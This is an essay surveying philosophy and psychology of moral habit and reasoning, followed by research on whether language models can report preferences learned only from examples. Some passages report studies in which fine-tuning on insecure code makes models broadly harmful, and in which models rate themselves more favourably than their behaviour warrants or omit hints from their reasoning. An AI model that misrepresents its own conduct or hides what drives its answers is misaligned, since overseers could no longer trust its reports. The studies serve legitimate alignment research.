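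This kind of goodness doesn't require an explanation, but Cullity, like Nyholm, connects giving reasons with respect for other people. Suppose a man has to block your driveway in an emergency. He gives you plenty of notice, apologises and offers to compensate you, but it never occurs to him to tell you why. He may have had an excellent reason and weighed your inconvenience properly, yet he has not treated you as someone he must answer to. It would not be disrespectful if he tried to explain and couldn't find the words. But if his explanation satisfies him and means nothing to you, he may need to try again, perhaps with a story or a comparison.

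People also benefit from putting their own moral responses into words, because someone who can't say what she is responding to has less assurance that it is important. But if a cleverer person out-argues her, Cullity thinks she may do better to distrust her skill in debate than her judgement. This may also have applied to Royzman and colleagues' students, who dropped perfectly good reasons under questioning. Cullity leaves open when, in general, people should trust a hunch they can't articulate over their own attempts to justify it.

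In some cases he thinks it is better not to explain. Stalin had a sentence added to his official biography saying that he never showed any vanity. Even a sincere person is thinking about her own virtue if she keeps quiet about her achievements because that would be modest. A truly modest person wouldn't need that reason.

Cullity discusses people who risked their lives to hide Jews from the Nazis and had little to say about why. "It's pretty near impossible not to help," one told an interviewer. Cullity sees a particularly pure form of goodness in this, because the rescuers were attending to the people in danger and not to their own reasons. But an informer who found it impossible not to report his neighbours might have just as little to say, and we wouldn't admire him for it. We can admire the rescuers' silence because we can easily state the reason they didn't give, which is that the people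 they hid would otherwise have been killed.

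## In human upbringing, do reasons come after habits?

Aristotle thought that children must learn to act well before they can understand why they should. He says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we become just by doing just actions, as we become builders by building. He expected his lectures on ethics to be useless to anyone who had grown up with bad habits.

Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, explains this order with two phrases of Aristotle's. Someone who has "the that" knows that an act is noble or just. Someone who also has "the because" understands why it is. Suppose a father tells his daughter that it is just to share her toys. At first she takes his word for it. He also makes sure she shares, and with enough practice she comes to enjoy sharing itself, even when nobody praises her. Burnyeat thinks she has then found out for herself that what her father said was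 true, though she still can't say why. That understanding comes later, with practical wisdom, and it also corrects her sense of which acts are just.

Burnyeat argues that a child can learn what is fair through enjoyment, but only if she enjoys the fair act for what it is. If she likes sharing because it is fair, and not because she gets a sweet afterwards, she already values fairness, and being told about fairness could not have brought her to that. She picks up a general attitude from many particular cases rather than a rule. Aristotle doubted that neat rules could capture what is just.

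But a child can learn to enjoy taunting outsiders in the same way, and it may feel just as much like a discovery. Aristotle would reply that only noble acts are pleasant by nature, but she can't tell from her pleasure whether an act is noble. So habit gives her knowledge only if her upbringing was good, and she needs "the because" to find out whether it was.

There is also a gap between doing what adults insist on and caring whether it is noble. In *Aristotle on shame and learning to be good*, Jimenez thinks shame fills this gap. A boy who is ashamed of having grabbed the biggest slice is thinking about what kind of act it was, not only about the scolding. He isn't virtuous yet, but he can already be guided by something that matters to virtuous people.

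### The courtyard and the palace

In *Reason and Habit*, a paper first given in 1963, the British philosopher of education R. S. Peters (1974) turned Aristotle's order into a puzzle. Parents have to stop a toddler from biting long before she can follow a justification. They also hope she will grow up to question her habits when there is reason to, but the training that makes her reliable might leave her unable to do so. Peters called this the paradox of moral education. He wrote that children have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". The puzzle involves no contradiction, and Peters thought that only the study of child development could solve it.

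Peters offered part of a solution, which Cuypers (2014) describes, by separating the form of morality from its content. The content is local and concrete, such as a community's rules about property. The form consists of principles such as impartiality, respect for persons and considering everyone's interests. A child can absorb the content by habit and later use the form to examine it. This explains what she could do once she can reason about morality, but not how she becomes able to.

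Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, finds a more detailed answer in John Locke, who thought that whatever makes us most uneasy at the moment usually determines what we do. Locke's example is a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and money but still goes to the tavern when the thirst returns at the usual hour. People can escape this because they can hold off acting on a desire while they think. Thinking helps only if it produces a new and stronger uneasiness about doing wrong, and on Harðarson's reading it does so only in people with the right habits. Locke therefore wanted parents to get children used to resisting their desires from an early age. He also recommended mathematics, mainly to give people practice in following an argument.

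This resolves much of the puzzle, because the habit of stopping to think doesn't compete with reason. Locke's other recommendation is more doubtful. He wanted children to love praise and dread disgrace, so that they would behave well when nobody was watching. But a child trained this way depends on the opinions of the people around her. Huckleberry Finn was ashamed of helping Jim for this reason. Locke saw that love of praise was not yet virtue, and called it a stock onto which educators could later graft true principles.

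Vigani argues in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education* that there is no paradox, because the puzzle wrongly assumes that parents form habits by mindless drill. Aristotle says we need teachers to become good, whereas drill would need only enforcers. He also says that habituation continues into adulthood, so it must overlap with teaching. Vigani's main example is the habit of saying "please" and "thank you". A parent who asks "What do you say?" explains nothing, but the child has to notice whether she is requesting something or has just received it. The historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji likewise holds that habituation involves assessing a situation and seeing what it requires. They are probably right about how parents form such habits, but a child could become very good at noticing when to say thank you without ever wondering why people should say it.

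### Asking the teacher why

Julia Annas thinks a good learner asks for reasons from early on. An apprentice electrician who copies her teacher exactly can wire only houses like the ones they have worked on together, and because she can't tell what matters from what doesn't, she may copy his bad habits too. To do better, she has to ask why he ran the cable where he did. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Annas's 2011 book, *Intelligent Virtue*, a learner of virtue must grasp the reasons behind her teachers' actions before she can decide correctly in new situations. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, thinks this helps to explain how habituation can produce more than a routine. A practised person's intelligence still guides what she does, even though she no longer thinks through every step.

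On this account, the girl with the toys will soon ask why she should share with a brother who breaks things. She will learn much more if her father says that her brother has no toys of his own than if he says "because I told you to", because she can apply the first answer to other children.

Vigani points out that habit still matters if virtue is like a skill, since even the best athletes and musicians spend a lot of time on drills. The comparison is also limited. The apprentice's question about the cable has an answer because everyone wants the lights to work and the house not to burn down. But a moral learner can also ask whether her teacher's aims are any good, and she can't find out by becoming more skilled at pursuing them. Annas (2023) thinks this question comes later, when we are old enough to reflect on the virtues our culture taught us and ask whether they aim at the good or are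 merely conventional, or even deeply misguided. So she keeps part of Aristotle's order, because the learner asks early on for reasons to do things one way and not another, but criticises the whole practice only once she has some experience of it.

### From balancing blocks to explaining them

None of this explains how knowledge contained in a habit could turn into something a child can say. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that children first master a task and then re-encode what they know, several times over. She called the process representational redescription, and in *Beyond Modularity* (1992) she distinguished four levels:

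1. Implicit: the child has a procedure that works, but it runs as a whole, and she can't use parts of it for anything else.
2. First explicit level: she has re-encoded the procedure in a simpler form that leaves out much of the detail. She can now connect it with other things she knows, but she isn't conscious of it.
3. Second explicit level: she is conscious of what she knows but can't yet put it into words.
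4. Third explicit level: she holds the knowledge in a form close to language, so she can state it and other people can dispute it.

In practice Karmiloff-Smith usually treated the last two levels together, because she had little evidence that separated them.

Her best-known evidence comes from an experiment she published with Bärbel Inhelder in 1974. They asked children to balance blocks across a narrow bar. Some blocks were symmetrical, and others had a weight at one end, which was sometimes hidden. Four- and five-year-olds did well because they treated every block as a new problem and slid it about until they felt it balance. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse because they put every block on the bar at its midpoint. When a weighted block fell off, they tried the midpoint again more carefully, then set the block aside as impossible to balance. With their eyes shut, they could balance the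 same blocks by feel. Children of eight or nine balanced all the blocks and could explain that weight mattered as well as length.

The six-year-olds had not lost the earlier skill. They had formed a theory that things balance in the middle, which was right for most objects they had met but wrong for weighted blocks, and they followed it even when they could have done better by feel. Younger children had no such theory. Karmiloff-Smith argues that success, not failure, leads children to re-encode what they know, and that this happens separately for each skill rather than in everything at a certain age. Spensley (1995), in *Representational Redescription and the Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, notes that Karmiloff-Smith's theory therefore covers only what happens after a child can already do a task, and doesn't explain how the child learned to do it.

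Language shows a similar gap between skill and explanation. Karmiloff-Smith (1986) compared children's spontaneous corrections of their own speech with their answers to questions about language. She concluded that awareness of language has little or no role in learning to speak, but that knowledge encoded in words is essential to a child's development overall.

Karmiloff-Smith worked on subjects such as language, physics and drawing, so applying her theory to morals is an extension. For example, a girl who shares easily with her friends might form the simple idea that everyone gets the same. For a while she would judge worse than before, insisting on an equal slice for a friend who has just had lunch. Later she could state the rule, hear what is wrong with it and improve it. If moral development follows this course, some of the damage that articulation seems to do may be temporary, as it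 was with the blocks. But an off-balance block falls, while an unfair division may bother only the child who loses by it, so the girl may get little of the feedback that Railton thinks is needed. It is also hard to say what would count as mastering sharing.

### Piaget and Kohlberg

The classic studies of moral development focused on what children can say. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget described a shift from treating rules as fixed by adults to treating them as agreements that people can change together. He told children about one boy who breaks fifteen cups by accident and another who breaks one cup while trying to steal jam. Younger children tended to think the first boy was naughtier because he did more damage, while older ones considered what the boys had meant to do. Piaget thought children make this shift mainly by playing and arguing with their peers, because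 an adult can simply insist on a rule without discussing it.

Kohlberg extended the sequence into adulthood. He asked people about dilemmas, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave and ignored whether they answered yes or no. The reasons in the table are invented examples.

| Stage | What makes an act right | A possible reason about Heinz |
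|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying and avoiding punishment | He shouldn't, because he would go to prison |
| 2 | Serving one's interests, with fair exchange | He should, because he will need her help one day |
| 3 | Being good in the eyes of people close by | He should, because a good husband would |
| 4 | Keeping the law and the social order | He shouldn't, because no one is safe if people steal when they are desperate |
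| 5 | Rights and rules that people could agree on | He should, because a right to life comes before a right to property |
| 6 | Principles anyone could accept from any position | He should, because even the druggist would agree if he were the one dying |

Kohlberg's group followed 58 American boys for about twenty years. Most moved through the stages in order, but few reached the fifth. The researchers found so little sign of the sixth that they stopped scoring it separately.

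The stages describe how people defend their judgements, which can differ from how they make them, as the paired stories about Frank, Evan and Dennis show. The stages are therefore a poor guide to a child's dispositions, but a reasonable measure of whether she can state and defend a moral view. Peters thought Kohlberg paid too little attention to training, because someone can give excellent reasons and still lack the self-control to act on them.

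### Teaching people to give better reasons

If people can acquire this ability through practice, a teacher should be able to help. Moshe Blatt, Kohlberg's student, led a class of eleven- and twelve-year-olds in discussing dilemmas and pointed out arguments about one stage above their own. Most of them advanced. In a further study in state schools, pupils who discussed dilemmas with a leader gained about a third of a stage more than those who did not (Blatt and Kohlberg, 1975). Ordinary teachers later got similar results, but when the researchers returned a year after that project, none of them were still holding the discussions.

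*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schläfli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) combined 55 studies of programmes for school pupils, students and adults. All the studies used Rest's Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma and rank a list of considerations by importance. Programmes built on discussing dilemmas raised scores by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, a modest effect, compared with 0.09 for ordinary courses in humanities and social studies. Programmes lasting a few weeks did better than very short ones, and adults over 23 gained more than younger people. The age result is encouraging for anyone who learns to give reasons long after forming habits, although adults who sign up for such a programme may be unusually keen. People taking the test only have to recognise a good reason, which is easier than thinking of one, and weeks of comparing reasons in class give them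 practice at this.

Better moral reasoning doesn't guarantee better conduct, but roughly three-quarters of the about 75 studies Augusto Blasi reviewed in 1980 reported some connection between the two. Delinquents usually reasoned at lower stages than other young people. This correlation might arise because both reasoning and conduct depend on intelligence or a stable home. Jack Arbuthnot and Donald Gordon published a better test in 1986. They studied 48 teenagers whose teachers considered them aggressive or disruptive, and held weekly dilemma discussions with some of them for four or five months. Afterwards, those in the discussions reasoned better than the others, were sent to the principal less often and had less trouble with the police. As with the students who bought less meat, the arguments may not fully explain the improvement, because the teenagers also spent months with adults who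 took their opinions seriously.

### Infants and three-year-olds

Aristotle's order would need revising if children made moral evaluations before anyone had trained them. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 26 of 28 infants aged six or ten months reached for the helper.

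A much larger attempt to repeat this, ManyBabies 4, failed. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and 567 provided usable data. In the version with a struggling climber, 49 per cent chose the helper, as we would expect if they chose at random. *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) fixed one of the study's reported statistics without changing its conclusions.

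The failure concerns one scene and one measure. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* cites many studies in which infants favoured helpers in other scenes, such as one where a puppet returns a dropped ball. However, the infants it tested did not reliably evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently. Even a real preference for helpers might not be a moral one. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* argues that infants treat helping as a sign that one character cares about another, which is different from thinking the helper is good. Studies of infants are therefore currently weak evidence that moral evaluation comes before upbringing.

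Studies of preschool children are a more serious problem for the view that reasons always come after habits. Judith Smetana (1981) asked 44 children between two and a half and five about ordinary misdeeds at nursery school. They thought hitting another child would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it, but were more willing to accept sitting in the wrong place if no rule forbade it. Elliot Turiel, who developed the theory behind this work, reported that children gave reasons for similar distinctions. One five-year-old accepted that a school could let children take their clothes off, because that was the school's rule, but not that it could let them hit each other, because hitting hurts people.

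He may have been repeating what adults had told him, and the reason a child gives may not be the one she used to judge. Researchers can check this by keeping the act the same and changing whether it causes harm. Philip Zelazo, Charles Helwig and Anna Lau did so in 1996 with stories about strange animals that liked being hit and felt pain when stroked. Children from three to five mostly judged the acts by whether they hurt the animal, although the youngest found these reversed stories harder. A child who had only learned a habit of condemning hitting would have condemned it here too.

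So by three or four, children have at least one reason that they can both state and use. Their habits are far from complete at that age, so habits and reasons develop together for years. This fits the views of Annas and Vigani better than a reading of Aristotle in which training ends before reasons begin. It counts less against Burnyeat's reading, because "it hurts him" explains why hitting is wrong only to someone who already minds hurting people.

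Children can also state a rule well before they follow it. Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris (2013) gave children aged three to eight some stickers that they could share with another child. Children of every age said that they and others ought to share equally. The younger ones kept most of the stickers, as they had predicted they would. Only the seven- and eight-year-olds gave away about half. In Burnyeat's terms, the three-year-olds believed that sharing was fair, but they had not yet learned it.

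## Can a language model report preferences it learned only from examples?

It is hard to tell how well children can describe the habits they have acquired, because adults talk to them about right and wrong while training them, and a child who gives a reason may be repeating what an adult said. With a language model, researchers can fine-tune it on examples of choices, with no reasons or rules stated, and then ask it what its choices depend on. They also know the correct answer, whereas Cushman and colleagues had to infer people's principles from their ratings of paired stories.

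In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in a variety of invented situations, without labelling either option (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*). When they asked a model trained on risky choices to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

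Wang and colleagues repeated the training with a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, and found that it had much the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity. In the model trained on safe choices, these numbers were associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represented caution before fine-tuning, and that training strengthened this representation, which affects both the model's choices and what it writes about itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained to write insecure code.

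If this explanation is right, a model can describe its tendency correctly without examining any of its choices. But the explanation works best when an existing concept fits the tendency, and there is no word for, say, someone who wants a loud vacuum cleaner with a long hose and a small dirt container.

### A hundred characters with random tastes

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on equally arbitrary tastes. They made up 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing between flats and Thor choosing between refrigerators. Each character's options differed in five fixed attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A positive weight means the character wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight means he wants less.

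The character chooses whichever option has the higher score:

Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is the weight on an attribute, and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that decibels and feet of hose are comparable. To compare options A and B, we can subtract B's value from A's on each attribute, divide by the attribute's range, multiply by the weight and add up the results. The total is positive if A is preferred and negative if B is.

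One published prompt is about which of two central vacuum systems Jason Bourne would prefer. The table's figures for A and B come from that prompt, but the ranges and weights are made up for illustration.

| Attribute | A | B | Range | (A − B) ÷ range | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 500 | −0.658 | 60 | −39.5 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 20 | 0.15 | 30 | 4.5 |
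| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.4 | −70 | −28.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 35 | 0.4 | 90 | 36.0 |
| Filtration (per cent) | 97 | 95 | 10 | 0.2 | −10 | −2.0 |

The total is −29.0, so this Bourne chooses B. In training, the model receives the two descriptions and the answer, but never the weights. One answer reveals little about the weights, since many other sets would also lead to B. The model receives 50 choices for each character, or 5,000 in all.

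The researchers then had to find out what the model had learned, which might differ from what they had tried to teach it. They gave it 50 new choices for each character and estimated its weights by logistic regression. If P is the probability that the model chooses A, and d₁ to d₅ are the rescaled differences, the regression assumes that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅

and looks for the values of b that best account for the choices. If a slightly longer hose regularly decides the matter, hose reach gets a large b. These estimates describe the model's operative principle for that character.

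Finally, in separate conversations, the researchers showed the model pairs of options and told it to report the weight it put on each attribute without announcing a choice. They averaged ten such reports for each character. Because the model never chose and reported in the same conversation, it could not work out the weights from its earlier choices.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
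|---|---|---|
| Target weights and weights shown by choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports of the original model and choices of the trained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports and choices of the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports and choices for new characters, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

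A correlation of 0.5 means that the reports account for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights. But common sense cannot explain this correlation. The weights were random, so a model that guessed what most people want in a vacuum cleaner would get them right only by luck. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, the answers were almost unrelated to the weights that the trained models used.

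Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights. They showed the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to about 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The last two rows of the table cover 100 new characters whose tastes the models had never learned from examples. In one case, Jean Valjean chooses a breakfast cereal. In these rows, the first pair of correlations is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model's general idea of what Valjean would like could produce both its choices and its reports. The improvement after training is more interesting, because the training contained no information about these characters.

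Some of the improvement may still come from the model learning how to use the rating scale. The prompt has the model rate how heavily it weighted each attribute from −100 to 100, but doesn't explain what a negative weight means. A model whose choices favor less noise might at first report +80 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, and then learn from the examples to write −80. This would raise the correlation for both old and new characters without giving the model better access to what drives its choices. We can't tell from the correlations alone how much of the gain came from learning this convention.

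### Choosing well long before reporting well

About a year later, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) with Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download and inspect. They trained each model on the choices of 100 characters, but never on reports of preferences, and tested copies saved at different points in training.

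They measure faithful self-report by correlating the weights a model reports with the weights its choices reveal. A model can therefore be faithful even if it has learned the wrong weights, as long as it reports the weights it uses.

Early in training, the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, already made choices that followed the target weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its faithfulness was only about 0.25. Later in training, the correlation had risen a little, to 0.92, while faithfulness had risen to 0.83. More practice at choosing had made the model able to report its preferences, much as Karmiloff-Smith thought children become able to describe a skill some time after mastering it.

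The comparison with children is limited, because the delay does not seem to be general. In Atkinson and colleagues' 15 training runs with Google's Gemma 4 models, either choosing and reporting improved together or reporting stayed poor. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model ended with both correlations high, while the other runs that learned to choose well had a faithfulness of 0.3 or less. So a model can learn to choose well without learning to report its preferences well, and the order in which the two abilities appear depends on the model.

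Model size also seems to affect whether a model learns to report its preferences. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but none learned to report the new attribute weights. The 4- and 8-billion models ended up with negative faithfulness, so an attribute that counted in favour of an option in their choices tended to count against it in their reports. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

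The models in these results reported their preferences without first writing out any reasoning. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, its reports early in training were much better. It may have generated some hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them, but this was a single training run, and the researchers did not establish what the reasoning contributed.

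### Where the preferences are stored

A difference in where training took effect may help explain why the later copy could report what the earlier one could not. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues had trained their models by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to each layer and leaving the original numbers alone, so they could switch off the additions one layer after another and see when performance suffered. The additions that mattered were five or six layers earlier in the faithful copy than in the unfaithful one.

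They suspect that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that put things into words. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report its preferences when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported them much better. Training only the later layers left faithfulness at about zero or below. This is good evidence that the location of the preferences matters, because training fewer layers helped only when the early ones were included.

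A report may accurately describe a process without arising from it. A person can likewise name a good reason for a judgement that she made on other grounds. Atkinson and colleagues therefore call a report "introspection" only if it is accurate and arises from the process that produces the choices.

The researchers looked for a common source of choosing and reporting in 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's tastes and chose well, but only one reported those tastes accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the added numbers contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones 0, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. In the accurate group, choosing and reporting both depended most on layer 38.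 In the inaccurate group, reporting depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their trained behaviour. This suggests that their reports and choices rely on many of the same parts, though the test works better for groups than for single models. The similarity scores overlapped a good deal, and an accurate reporter with a low score might be reporting correctly without relying much on the parts that produce its choices.

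### Training models to explain their own workings

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer three kinds of question about parts of their processing unrelated to taste. In the kind that is easiest to follow, the model receives a multiple-choice problem that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". It must say whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. The researchers can check this by removing the hint and seeing how the model answers.

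A second kind of question is about how the model's output would change if someone replaced part of its internal activity with activity from another sentence. For example, someone might replace the activity for "Paris" with the activity for "Rome" while the model completes a sentence about which country has Paris as its capital. The table shows how often each model gave a completely correct answer about Qwen3-8B.

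| Model giving the explanation | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without training in explanation | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B hardly ever reported that a hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the problems so that hints changed it about half the time. Models also tend to leave such hints out of their chains of thought. Training helped a lot, and it helped more when the model learned to explain itself than when a different model learned to explain it.

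Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so the model is explaining itself as it was before this training. Their third kind of question asked what sort of text activates a given internal pattern, and the results suggest that the explaining model's similarity to the original matters more than whether it is the same model. Llama-3.1-8B described its own patterns well, but the closely related Llama-3-8B described them about as well. A much larger related model, with 70 billion adjustable numbers, did worse, apparently because its internal activity is organised differently.

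Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single add-on to make models with many different implanted habits describe their own habits. It also worked for some models whose habits and training were quite unlike those used to train it. With the add-on, the share of correct descriptions rose with model size, from 38 per cent in the smallest of three Qwen3 models to 77 per cent in the largest. Without it, the share stayed below 10 per cent at every size. Training in reporting therefore made a large difference here, as it did for Li and colleagues, whereas the two GPT-4o models could already report their weights moderately well without such training.

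### Ordinary self-descriptions

When users ask a model why it chose something, the model usually hasn't had such training. Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tested eight versions of four models on choices between drugs, public policies and software, each described by four attributes. They fitted a regression to each model's choices, much as Plunkett and colleagues had done, and used it to predict new choices and the attribute that decided each one.

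The regression predicted the choice correctly 80 per cent of the time, but the attribute that the model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61 per cent of the time. This is better than the one in four expected from guessing at random among four attributes, although guessing only among the attributes on which the chosen option was ahead would also do better than one in four. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models almost never named packaging as the deciding attribute.

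Blandfort and Pawar (2026) give more reason for doubt in *Strangers to Themselves*. They ran nine sets of tests on 12 model versions from six laboratories, measuring, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They then asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations, such as for different school subjects. Predictions based on a general description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the models' actual behavior.

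When the models were given the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about the model itself, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28. Averaging what the other models predicted about themselves worked better, at 0.35. Newer and larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe how AI assistants behave, and that asking about the model itself mainly adds a flattering bias. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

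This is compatible with Plunkett and colleagues' result. They used random weights so that a model could succeed only by using what it had itself learned, since general knowledge would not help. Blandfort and Pawar tested everyday tendencies, which a model can predict fairly well from general knowledge, with little need for knowledge specific to itself. They also tried fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before it.

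### From vacuum cleaners to morals

None of the weights in these experiments is moral. The closest moral evidence comes from Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure computer code, either of which can make a model harmful in ways unrelated to trivia or code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored how harmful the models' answers to provocative questions were and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil.

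Across 15 models, the rank correlation between the models' harmfulness and their self-ratings was 0.79. The models had seen no descriptions of their own conduct, so the result is striking, but it resembles the "risk-seeking" answer more than the vacuum cleaner case. "Harmful" is a ready-made concept, and a model that has shifted towards villainous text may call itself a villain for the same reason. The self-ratings could also be too optimistic. After the second round of training, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score used only the worst of ten replies to each question.

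Reporting moral weights would be harder if a model had no stable weights to report. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using stories about wrongs such as cruelty, disloyalty and unfairness. If a model ranks these wrongs, and judges cruelty worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disloyalty, it should also judge cruelty worse than disloyalty. The models' preferences fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of choices, but the models followed that ranking at least nine times out of ten in only 8 sets.

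Swapping the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, but for three of the four it matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. A regression can produce the same illusion because it fits one set of weights to many choices. A model that reported those weights might look faithful while leaving out that its verdicts change with the order of the stories. These models answered without reasoning first, so their answers might be steadier if they reasoned in writing.

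A weighted sum may also be the wrong form for a moral principle. Someone who objects to the surgeon because the young man said no may not be subtracting his refusal from the number of lives saved. A report of five fixed weights also could not express Dancy's view that the same feature can count for one act and against another, as when the borrowed book turns out to be stolen.

Even a perfect report of a preference leaves open whether the preference is justified. If the model correctly reports that Bourne's choices favour noise, someone can still ask whether noise is worth wanting in a vacuum cleaner. Plunkett and colleagues had no reason to ask, since they had drawn the weights at random and no set was better justified than another. Some of the people who judged the stories about Frank and Evan not only noticed that physical contact had affected their ratings but also decided that it shouldn't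 have.

Researchers could train a model on verdicts that treat harm by physical contact as worse than harm without it, without ever mentioning contact, and then ask the model what its verdicts depend on. If it answered correctly, they could give it an argument that contact is morally irrelevant and see whether its later verdicts changed. They would also need to give the same argument to a copy that could not report the rule. If the verdicts of both copies changed equally, being able to state the rule would have made no difference.

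## Does explicit reasoning change a language model's moral verdicts?

A language model that can't report what its choices depend on might still choose differently if it reasons in writing first. Researchers can test this more cleanly with models than with people. When Bago and De Neys asked people to judge each dilemma twice, the quick first answer could influence the slower second one. A model starts each conversation afresh, so researchers can ask it the same question with reasoning switched off and then on, and compare the answers.

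### The same model with reasoning off and on

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, did this with five models and 100 scenarios, including trolley cases, harmless taboo violations and current disputes such as predictive policing. Each model judged each scenario three times in each setting, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also picked the ethical theory behind each verdict from six options, such as "utilitarian" (roughly, judging acts by how much good they do) and "deontological" (judging them by duties and rules). The table gives the length of the reasoning in tokens (words or parts of words).

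| Model | Average reasoning (tokens) | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated ground for a verdict more often than the verdict itself, which resembles Haidt's lawyer, who keeps the client and looks for a better argument. However, the ground is one of six labels, so it has more ways to change than the verdict, which has only two options. Both also vary by chance. When a model answered the same question three times in the same setting, its verdicts differed in up to 7 per cent of scenarios and its named theories in 4 to 22 per cent. Taking the majority answer removes only some of this variation, so reasoning probably didn't cause all the changes in the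 table.

With reasoning off, the five models disagreed about 21 scenarios, including versions of the footbridge case and the torture of a suspect to find a ticking bomb. With reasoning on, the average number of pairs of models that agreed about each of these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur warns that this increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. These scenarios were also selected because the models had disagreed about them, so chance alone would tend to raise agreement the second time. All five models had agreed about the other 79 scenarios, so agreement there could only stay the same or fall, and it fell on four.

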